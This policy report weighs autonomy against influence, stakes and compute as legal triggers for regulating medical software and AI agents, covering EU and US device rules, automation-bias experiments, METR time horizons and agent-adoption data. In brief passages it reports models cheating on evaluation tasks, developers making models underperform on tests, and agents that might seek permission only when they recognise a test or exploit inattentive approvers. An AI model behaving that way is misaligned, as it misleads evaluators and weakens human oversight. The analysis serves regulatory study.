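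The rule classifies software by the stakes, as the grid does, but not by how much the software influences a decision. Read literally, it could put a program in class III for supplying one small fact to a doctor who is treating a heart attack. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national representatives, tried to restore the influence axis in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The guidance matches the grid's Category IV with class III, Category III with class IIb, and Categories I and II with class IIa.

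Six of the nine cells therefore lead to class IIa and none to class I. The law firm Gleiss Lutz observes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in the lowest class. Rule 11 can also affect which duties apply under the AI Act, which treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the product needs an independent check. A medical AI system in class IIa usually meets that condition, and one in class I does not.

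Software that controls a machine normally takes the machine's class. Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. An automatic insulin doser is in class III, for example, because it measures glucose and sets the dose itself. Rule 22 comes close to classifying devices by their autonomy, but it covers only devices that treat patients, so it doesn't apply to a machine that acts alone on something trivial.

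### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

Congress removed some software from device law altogether in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss:

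1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A program that reads a patient's chart, recommends an antibiotic and shows the relevant guideline and laboratory results could qualify. The stroke software can't qualify because it analyses images, no matter how carefully the radiologist works. The insulin doser can't either, because it acts without recommending anything to a professional.

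The fourth criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to make possible, so a program would keep its exemption even if doctors accepted every recommendation within two seconds. None of the four criteria mentions how ill the patient is, so the exemption can cover advice about chemotherapy as well as advice about a mild rash. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can bring software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but only by issuing a formal order.

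In 2022, the FDA issued guidance interpreting the criteria. Covington reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions that the statute doesn't contain. The agency replaced that guidance in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. This makes the quality of human review more important, because a doctor given a single recommendation only has to agree with it rather than choose from a list.

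The FDA also relaxed its policy on wellness products and no longer plans to focus on those that measure things like blood glucose. A company could therefore sell a glucose tracker for general fitness, and a customer with diabetes might use its estimates to decide how much insulin to inject.

| Product | 2014 grid | EU device class | US decision-support exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness tracker | Outside the grid | None, without a medical purpose | Not needed if the wellness policy applies |
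| Stroke queue software | III | IIb, following the MDCG guidance | No, because it analyses images |
| Automatic insulin doser | Outside the grid, III or IV by analogy | III | No, because it acts without a clinician |

### Do clinicians really review the output?

The US exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can check a recommendation will catch its mistakes. **Automation bias**, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it, makes that doubtful. IMDRF warned in 2014 that users might become "habituated and over-reliant" on software, and experiments have since measured how much a wrong suggestion affects decisions.

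In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. All of them could check the suggestion against the whole mammogram.

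In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether better explanations help. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model, and others came from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in people aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

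| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, from 73 percent without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Up 2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | Down 9.1 points |

The heat maps changed the harm from the biased model so little that the difference could have been due to chance. Hospitals may still have good reason to use such software, because on these figures, advice without heat maps would do more harm than good only if more than about a fifth of it came from the biased model. But the benefit comes much more from the model being right than from clinicians noticing when it is wrong.

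Neither experiment put a real patient at risk. In real practice, people may be more careful, but they may also be busier and more tired. The most experienced radiologists still rejected many of the wrong suggestions, so a law can reasonably count human review as some protection. But these results are a poor basis for exempting software altogether because a person reviews its output.

### Should oversight replace influence?

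IMDRF published new guidance in January 2025 that supplements the grid. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists features that a manufacturer should describe, and separates the output's role in a decision from the software's "degree of autonomy". It has four levels of autonomy:

- **Non-autonomous:** a person considers the output when deciding.
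- **Supervised:** the output takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can step in.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect without a person only in some cases.
- **Autonomous:** the output takes effect without any intervention.

The conditional level has no counterpart among the OECD's four levels, though it describes a common arrangement. IMDRF gives the example of software that searches health records for people who may have prediabetes. It looks well supervised because a clinician reviews everyone it flags, but nobody learns about the patients it misses. The same happens to job applicants when software ranks them too low for the recruiter to open their CVs.

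IMDRF doesn't turn these levels into risk classes, but it does suggest a way to rate risk when nobody knows how often software will fail. The method is to assume that it will fail, then consider how bad the result would be and what else might prevent harm. In the prediabetes example, a missed patient is unlikely to suffer irreversible harm, and their doctor has other chances to spot the condition. The same method could suit general AI models, whose failure rates are at least as hard to estimate.

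The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (December 2025) would rewrite Rule 11 along the lines of the 2014 grid. The draft makes class I the default and distinguishes between informing and driving clinical management. But it also puts software for "a non-serious situation" in class IIa. When several parts of the rule apply, the highest class applies, so COCIR thinks no software would be left in class I. COCIR adds that a manufacturer could get a lower class for a product by writing that it "informs" decisions when it drives them.

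COCIR would replace the influence axis with oversight by a health professional:

| Oversight | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | III | IIb | I |
| By a health professional | IIa | IIa | I |

This proposal is close to an autonomy tier combined with a measure of stakes. COCIR argues that oversight is easier to audit than influence, because an authority can ask whether a qualified person reviews the output, with the power to reject it, before anyone acts on it. This is fair, but the proposal depends heavily on effective review. Software that chooses a treatment for acute stroke would drop from class III to IIa if a doctor oversaw it, and the experiments suggest that a doctor would miss many of its errors.

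COCIR's own objection also applies to the proposal. The class would depend on whether the manufacturer *intends* a professional to oversee the output, and a manufacturer can write that in a manual as easily as it can write "informs". COCIR cites the 2025 IMDRF guidance in support, but that guidance keeps the output's role as a separate feature and does not rank autonomy above it.

The Commission also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act's Annex I where the high-risk requirements apply directly. Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz, but agreed that the Commission could limit the Act's application where device law gives equal protection.

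The wider device reform is still under way. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December. The same day, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband's members sell such checks and COCIR's members pay for them, so both groups have a financial interest in the rules.

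### What carries over to AI tiers

How much medical software influences a decision can differ from how independently it acts. The stroke software rearranges the radiologist's queue without asking anyone, so it has some autonomy, but the radiologist still reads every scan, and the software mainly affects how soon. A program that suggests a diagnosis never acts by itself, yet it may determine the outcome if doctors nearly always agree with it. Tiers based only on autonomy would rank the queue software higher. The grid puts both in the same category if the patients' conditions are equally serious, because sorting patients by urgency and helping with a diagnosis both count as driving clinical management. The diagnostic program would move up a category only if its manufacturer intended its output to serve as the diagnosis itself.

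Independence still matters when software acts directly. A patient using an insulin calculator can notice that the suggested dose is ten times the usual one, but an automatic doser may deliver that dose before anyone checks it. Many AI agents both advise and act, so a scheme for them would need to measure their influence when they advise and their independence when they act.

Neither measure reflects the stakes. The grid accounts for them with a separate rating of the patient's condition, so software that treats or diagnoses can fall anywhere from Category II to Category IV. AI tiers could include a similar rating, based on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much time there would be to notice it.

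### Why a general agent doesn't fit the grid

The grid's ratings depend on the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, so it works best for a product with one purpose. If the statement covers several conditions, IMDRF applies the highest category that any of them would get. That is sensible for a blood test program used for both anaemia and heart disease. But a general agent that can discuss any illness would always be in Category IV, even for someone who only asks about hay fever, unless its developer excluded medical uses. Developers can avoid the AI Act's high-risk category in the same way.

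Rating each conversation separately wouldn't solve the problem, because the stakes may be unknown when the conversation starts. Someone who asks an agent about a headache probably has a minor complaint but could be having a stroke. The agent would have to make a preliminary diagnosis before it knew which rules applied.

Agents also combine tools in ways that the tools' makers didn't plan. Under the grid, each piece of medical software keeps its own category even when it becomes a module in a larger system. For example, an agent could take readings from a glucose tracker, pass them to a dose calculator and send the result to a pump. The tracker might be in Category I and the calculator in Category II, but the combined system would dose insulin automatically, which neither manufacturer would have described as its product's purpose.

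## Can autonomy be measured well enough to be a legal trigger?

Autonomy is harder to measure than training compute, partly because people use the word both for what a system is allowed to do without a person and for what it is able to do. A regulator can check a product's permissions fairly easily, but they change whenever someone alters a setting or adds a tool. Ability is more stable, but results from the best-known test of it could be wrong by a factor of two. A law could use either, as long as it specified which one and who had to measure it.

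### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. Their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault that makes an online shop charge some customers twice:

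| Level | User's role | How the repair happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer finds the fault and plans the repair. The agent explains code or suggests lines on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent writes tests while the programmer rewrites the payment code. The programmer can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the repair but asks for advice, such as how to treat past orders. The programmer can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
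| 4 | Approver | The agent does all the work. It stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as changing the live site. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes and releases the repair. The programmer can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The model and its tools could be identical in all five rows.

### Scales that disagree

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, includes a scale based on what a system can do. Systems at the lowest level do one automated task, those at the next level do a range of them, and those at the top do every task without oversight. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale based on what an agent is permitted to do. At A0 it may only observe, at A1 it may recommend, at A2 it may act once a person approves, at A3 it may act alone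 within set limits, and at A4 it may also delegate to other agents.

These scales can put the same two products in opposite orders. Consider a coding agent that asks before it releases any change, and a small program that restarts crashed servers without asking anyone:

| Product | Range of tasks | Permission | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Level 2 or higher | A2 | Level 4, approver |
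| Restart program | Level 1 | A3 | Level 5, observer |

The coding agent is the more autonomous product when judged by range, but not when judged by human involvement. Even scales of human involvement give different results. Feng and colleagues' scale places the agent one level below the top, while the OECD's framework would rate its autonomy "low" because the agent makes a release only if a person agrees. If a statute put duties on "highly autonomous" systems without choosing a scale, people could dispute whether those duties applied to the agent.

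### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone if its task is simple. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator that runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy but low agency.

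This is right about products, and it is useful to regulators, who could require an approval step without asking anyone to build a weaker model. But the choice is easy to reverse and sometimes makes little difference to the risk. Feng and colleagues themselves criticise company safety policies that treat an agent as more dangerous if it can earn money by itself. They point out that an agent that can earn the same money after one click of approval poses a similar risk. The same criticism applies to a law whose duties rise sharply between levels 4 and 5.

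### What an autonomy certificate would have to prove

Feng and colleagues propose **autonomy certificates**, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, nonprofit or company would issue it after private tests. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though minor updates could go through faster.

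One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help the agent needs to reach a required success rate on a set of tasks. The tester first runs the agent without help. If it reaches the required rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the tester tries again while giving approvals, then while giving advice as well, and so on until the agent succeeds.

That procedure is flawed for legal purposes because it can give a low autonomy level to an agent that acts alone but badly. Suppose an agent releases faulty code without asking and so fails the task. Its level falls because it needs a person's help to succeed, even though the certificate is supposed to rule out acting without permission. A regulator should instead record everything the agent tries to do without permission, whether or not it works.

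The regulator would need the exact version on sale, with its prompts, tools and every available setting. It would also need complete logs and a test environment in which the agent could do real damage, such as deleting a database. Inspecting the agent's code is cheaper, but Feng and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. After the test, the regulator would still have to confirm that customers were running the version it had tested. Cohen and colleagues also raised the problem that an agent might ask for permission only because it recognised the test.

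### How METR measures independent work

The best-known test of ability comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the **50 percent time horizon**. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

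1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. METR connects a model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and keeps it working, and runs it six times on each task.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has this form, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time:

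log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

A legislator who required a success rate higher than 50 percent would get a much shorter time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success but only about an hour and a half for 80 percent.

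Horizons have grown fast. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

### What the horizon leaves out

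The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR warns that it is not how long a model can act by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The restart program above would fail nearly all of METR's tasks, yet it could run unattended for years.

The estimates are also imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law set its threshold at 24 hours and a model scored 30 hours, the true figure could then be anywhere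 from 13 to 69 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis, so the measure is better at tracking progress than at showing whether a particular model exceeds a threshold.

Measurements are least precise for the most capable models, which matter most to a regulator. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure". Models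 also cheat, and METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert.

Tiers set at regular multiples of the horizon would not mark equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

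The largest uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most jobs don't have. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work and none met its standard for employees.

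Company data suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without help they completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, extrapolating METR's results gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI. Both sets of figures can be correct, since they describe different work. But a law with an eight-hour threshold would have to specify whose tasks counted, and developers near the threshold would prefer the messier ones, which give shorter horizons.

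### Settings, tools, approvals and teams of agents

Many products let the user change how often the agent asks for approval. A coding agent might require approval for every command by default but have a switch that allows everything. A certificate states the agent's maximum autonomy, so the switch should count even if few customers use it. Counting the switch gives the developer a reason to remove or lock it. This approach also puts careful customers in the same tier as careless ones, and it works poorly for open-source agents, because anyone can edit out the lock.

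A model can also become an agent when somebody else adds tools. Adding tools would invalidate a certificate, but a model sold without them may never have had one, and the company that adds them may not apply for one. Aguirre's test of what a system "can easily be made to" do would still cover such a model. To define "easily" precisely, a regulator could borrow from METR's method. It could connect each model to the same public scaffold, allow a fixed budget for adjustments, and test what the model can do alone.

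The drawback is that nearly every capable general model would count as autonomous, since almost any of them can work in a scaffold. A model that a company offers only as a chatbot would be in the same tier as an agent that runs a bank's servers. The trigger would mostly measure how capable the model was and would no longer depend on what either product is allowed to do.

Some users approve every request an agent makes. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can avoid this "meaningless rubber stamping", and how anyone would detect an agent that exploited a bored user to gain more freedom, but they leave both questions open. Approval rates alone can't show whether a user is paying attention, because an attentive user with a very good agent might also accept every request. A regulator could plant some harmful requests among the real ones and count how many the user refused. But the result would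 apply only to that person in that job, so it couldn't determine the regulatory tier of a product with a million users.

Finally, agents that each have little autonomy can form a system that has a lot. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another agent. One agent could write code, a second could approve it and a third could release it on the second's instructions. The first and third agents both wait for approval from their user, the second agent, so they might get certificates below level 5 even though no human takes part. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which doesn't help if every member's tier is low. A regulator would have to test the whole group and count only approvals from people.

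### Who classifies the system, and when?

Liu and colleagues designed their framework for organisations that build their own agents, and the person who fills in its form chooses the agent's autonomy level. Levels 1 and 2 of the user-role scale suggest low risk, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. The form also scores twelve features, including human supervision, the actions an agent can take, and whether anyone can undo them. One high score puts an agent in the top tier, so it may end up there even if the company understates its autonomy. Letting companies choose the level is sensible in a voluntary tool, but in a law it would let them influence their own duties.

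An outside certifier would remove that conflict of interest, but timing would still be a problem. The developer learns what a model can do after training it. The business that installs the agent chooses its tools and settings, perhaps months later, and can change them afterwards. How carefully people review the agent's requests becomes clear only with use. A law could make the developer certify the highest level of autonomy its product allows, and require anyone who raises that level to apply for a new certificate. Liu and colleagues similarly tell organisations to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change. But some agents can write or install new tools during a task, and could invalidate their certificates repeatedly within hours.

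### Autonomy compared with training compute

| Test of a good trigger | What an agent may do | What a model can do alone | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | At the design stage, until someone changes it | Only after training | Before training |
| Verifiable | With the product, its settings and its logs | With the model and at least a week or two of tests | With chip or billing records |
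| Hard to game | No, a nominal approval step may be enough | Partly, since a developer can make a model do badly on tests | Partly, since better methods get more ability from less compute |

Compute is a better trigger than autonomy for duties that start before training. A developer can plan to sell an agent that asks permission, but it can't know how long a task the finished model will be able to do alone.

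Compute and autonomy differ less in how easily they can be verified. No government can yet check compute figures independently, but a regulator with access to a model can run the autonomy tests itself. Compute is still the more precise measure. The EU accepts compute estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, and nobody can guarantee that accuracy for a time horizon.

Permissions are the easiest of the three to game. Cutting training compute usually makes a developer's model less capable. A real approval step makes an agent safer but less appealing to customers, who buy agents to save time. A nominal approval step barely reduces that appeal and leaves the risk unchanged, but the two can look identical in the product's documentation.

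## Do autonomy tiers still separate products when most of them are agents?

Autonomy tiers still separate general AI assistants from narrow software such as spam filters, but they no longer do much to separate the leading assistants from one another. Most of those assistants can now use tools to take actions, and some do so by default. People use these abilities much less than their availability suggests, so a tier based on what agents do in practice could still separate products, though it would be much harder to apply before release.

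A trigger is useful only if it leaves out a fair number of systems and the ones it catches are more dangerous than the ones it leaves out. Suppose a country has 100 AI products and ten of them are dangerous. If the upper tier contains 20 products, including nine of the dangerous ones, nearly half the products inspectors examine will be dangerous. If it contains 95 products, including all ten dangerous ones, about one in ten will be, which is hardly better than picking products at random. The larger tier works like a rule for all AI, so its duties will be too heavy for most products or too light for the dangerous ones.

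### How far agents have spread

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, screened 95 candidates and documented 30 widely used agents from public information available at the end of 2025. Developers had released 24 of the 30, or given them major agent features, in 2024 or 2025. The index rates autonomy on the five-level scale of user roles, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5:

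| Type of agent | Number in the index | Usual autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 |
| Browser agent | 5 | Levels 4–5 |
| Business workflow agent | 13 | Levels 1–2 while a business designs it, 3–5 once it runs |

One product can cover much of the scale. ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user, ranges from level 2 to level 4. Perplexity's Comet browser works at level 4 or 5 and gives users little chance to step in once a task has started. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 of its 30 agents as having "frontier levels of autonomy", and the developers of only four of those disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself.

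The index includes only products with at least level 2 autonomy, so it can't show what share of AI products are agents. Changes to software that people already had are better evidence. In April 2026, Microsoft made multi-step actions the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for customers with Microsoft 365 Copilot or Premium (Microsoft, 2026). A user can ask for a finished presentation, and Copilot will build and format the slides.

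Google has moved more cautiously. In March 2026, it began rolling out its Gemini assistant in Chrome to business customers, with the assistant on unless an administrator had disabled it (Google, 2026). But an assistant that drafts emails in a browser is not necessarily an agent. Auto browse, the feature that clicks through websites for the user, launched separately in January, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In August, Google gave the assistant to every Android user in the United States but limited auto browse to paying subscribers, as Dsilva explained in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026).

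OpenAI went furthest with "dots", which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A dot browses the web from its own cloud computer and works with over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that dots were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans and on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise.

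### How much independence people give them

Many people who could use an agent don't. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported in July that 10 million people a week used OpenAI's two agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. The figures come from different months, and agent use has probably grown since, but they suggest that fewer than one user in a hundred was using an agent.

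Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent Claude Code. The median turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

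Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. That is plausible, though they may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks.

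A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Whether this is "significant human oversight", the phrase in the Future of Life Institute's autonomy test, depends on which decisions count, since someone can choose the goal and oversee the result without reading the commands that produce it.

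### What happens to the three-factor count

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute put o3 in RT-2 because it was general and expert but not autonomous. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, so it should pass the generality and intelligence tests at least as easily. It also carries out multi-step tasks in the background. The only doubt is whether its user oversees it too closely for it to count as strongly autonomous.

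OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks ago. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Approval is the user's only decision, but OpenAI could argue that it is significant oversight because nothing consequential happens without it. That argument would probably fail under Aguirre's version of the test, which counts what a system "can easily be made to" do, because the developer could easily remove the approval step. If it failed, the dot would be in RT-3. OpenAI would then need a government's approval before training the model, and evidence before releasing it that nobody could remove its kill switch.

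Copilot in Excel could get the same score. It runs on general, capable models and can take many steps to restructure a workbook. An assistant that reformats a budget would then have the same duties as a dot, which can now sign in to websites for its user, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

Nearly all the leading assistants now get a point for autonomy, so a regulator learns very little from it. Most differences in score come from generality. AlphaFold and self-driving cars, for example, still score lower because they are narrow.

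### Finer levels or a higher bar

Legislators could divide strong autonomy into several levels, each with its own duties. This would separate Comet from a chat assistant that waits for its user after every answer. But if each product gets the highest level it can reach, many will still be near the top. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, asks for approval by default, yet Staufer and colleagues put it at level 5 once events such as a database change start its agents automatically.

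A law could rate each mode of a product separately, with lighter duties for ordinary chat than for unattended research. That works for duties such as logging and approval, but not for duties about training or security, because the same model may run in both modes. Every extra level also adds a boundary for companies and regulators to argue about.

Another option is to raise the bar as agents improve, for instance by counting autonomy as strong only if a system can do a full day's human work alone. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) shows how much the height of the bar matters. It estimated the share of sampled individual Codex users who had made at least one request above a given size by May 2026:

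| Human work the request would replace | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | 80.6 percent |
| More than one hour | 70.2 percent |
| More than eight hours | 25.6 percent |

A higher bar separates ambitious users from cautious users of the same product. If the law rates Codex by the largest tasks it can do, Codex could pass all three bars. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, an eight-hour bar would also have to rise to 80 hours within a year to leave a similar share of products below it.

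The more serious problem with raising the autonomy threshold over time, as with raising a compute threshold, is that it would exempt agents that are still as dangerous as when the rules covered them. This could be justified if defences had improved in the meantime, but a regulator would have to check that they had.

### Grading actions by what they can damage

A regulator could ignore how autonomous an agent is overall and look at what it may do without permission. Anthropic's data support this approach. The company had Claude rate nearly a million uses of tools by its business customers for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and then averaged the scores for similar actions:

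| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

These are rough estimates by a model, and Anthropic warns that some of the trades may have been simulations. Still, a tier based on autonomy alone would put the meeting reminders in a higher tier than the medical records.

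Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A law could therefore reserve its heavier duties for agents that can take irreversible or costly actions without approval. Some products already make a similar distinction. Ortiz reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval, and Dsilva writes that auto browse asks for confirmation before "some sensitive tasks". Developers would have a better incentive under such a law, because they could leave the upper tier by adding a real safeguard instead of making their products less useful.

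But the 0.8 percent of actions that are irreversible could still come from a large share of agents. If they were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992^100) of taking at least one irreversible action. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so many agents would take none. A regulator would still have to decide whether to judge an agent by what it has done or by what it could do, and almost any agent with access to email could do something irreversible.

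Reversibility also depends on the surroundings. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup. Reading a medical record changes nothing in the database, but if the agent shows the record to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure. A law that relies on approvals also needs people to read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

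Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its users' behaviour gives the argument some support. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would largely avoid the problem, since people would see far fewer requests.

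### Grading each deployment

Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", because it depends on the model, the product and the user together. Nannini and colleagues find that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. In their analysis, an agent's duties under EU law depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside itself and the people whose rights it affects. Tiers would therefore separate agents better if they graded deployments instead of products. A firm whose agent pays suppliers unattended would then face heavier duties than a firm that uses the same agent to draft letters.

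The drawback is that somebody has to grade a very large number of deployments, and nobody has a full view of them. Anthropic can't reliably link its business customers' separate requests into sessions, so it sees single actions rather than whole tasks. It estimated that a person was involved in 73 percent of tool uses, but it found that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform behind a business agent can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model.

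A deployment can also change tier without anyone formally deciding it should. An employee who starts by approving every command may switch on automatic approval after a few months, as many Claude Code users did. And assigning tiers to deployments can't support duties that start before training, because no deployment exists yet.

### What if catching most agents is the purpose?

Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's tiers need not see it as a defect that many products fall into RT-3. The tiers are meant to change what companies build, so how well they divide the products already on sale matters less. The institute wants developers to build "Tool AI", which it defines as AI that people can control with as much assurance as its tier requires. It argues that systems built for specific problems can deliver almost all the benefits that companies promise from AGI, including safer roads and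 better cancer diagnosis.

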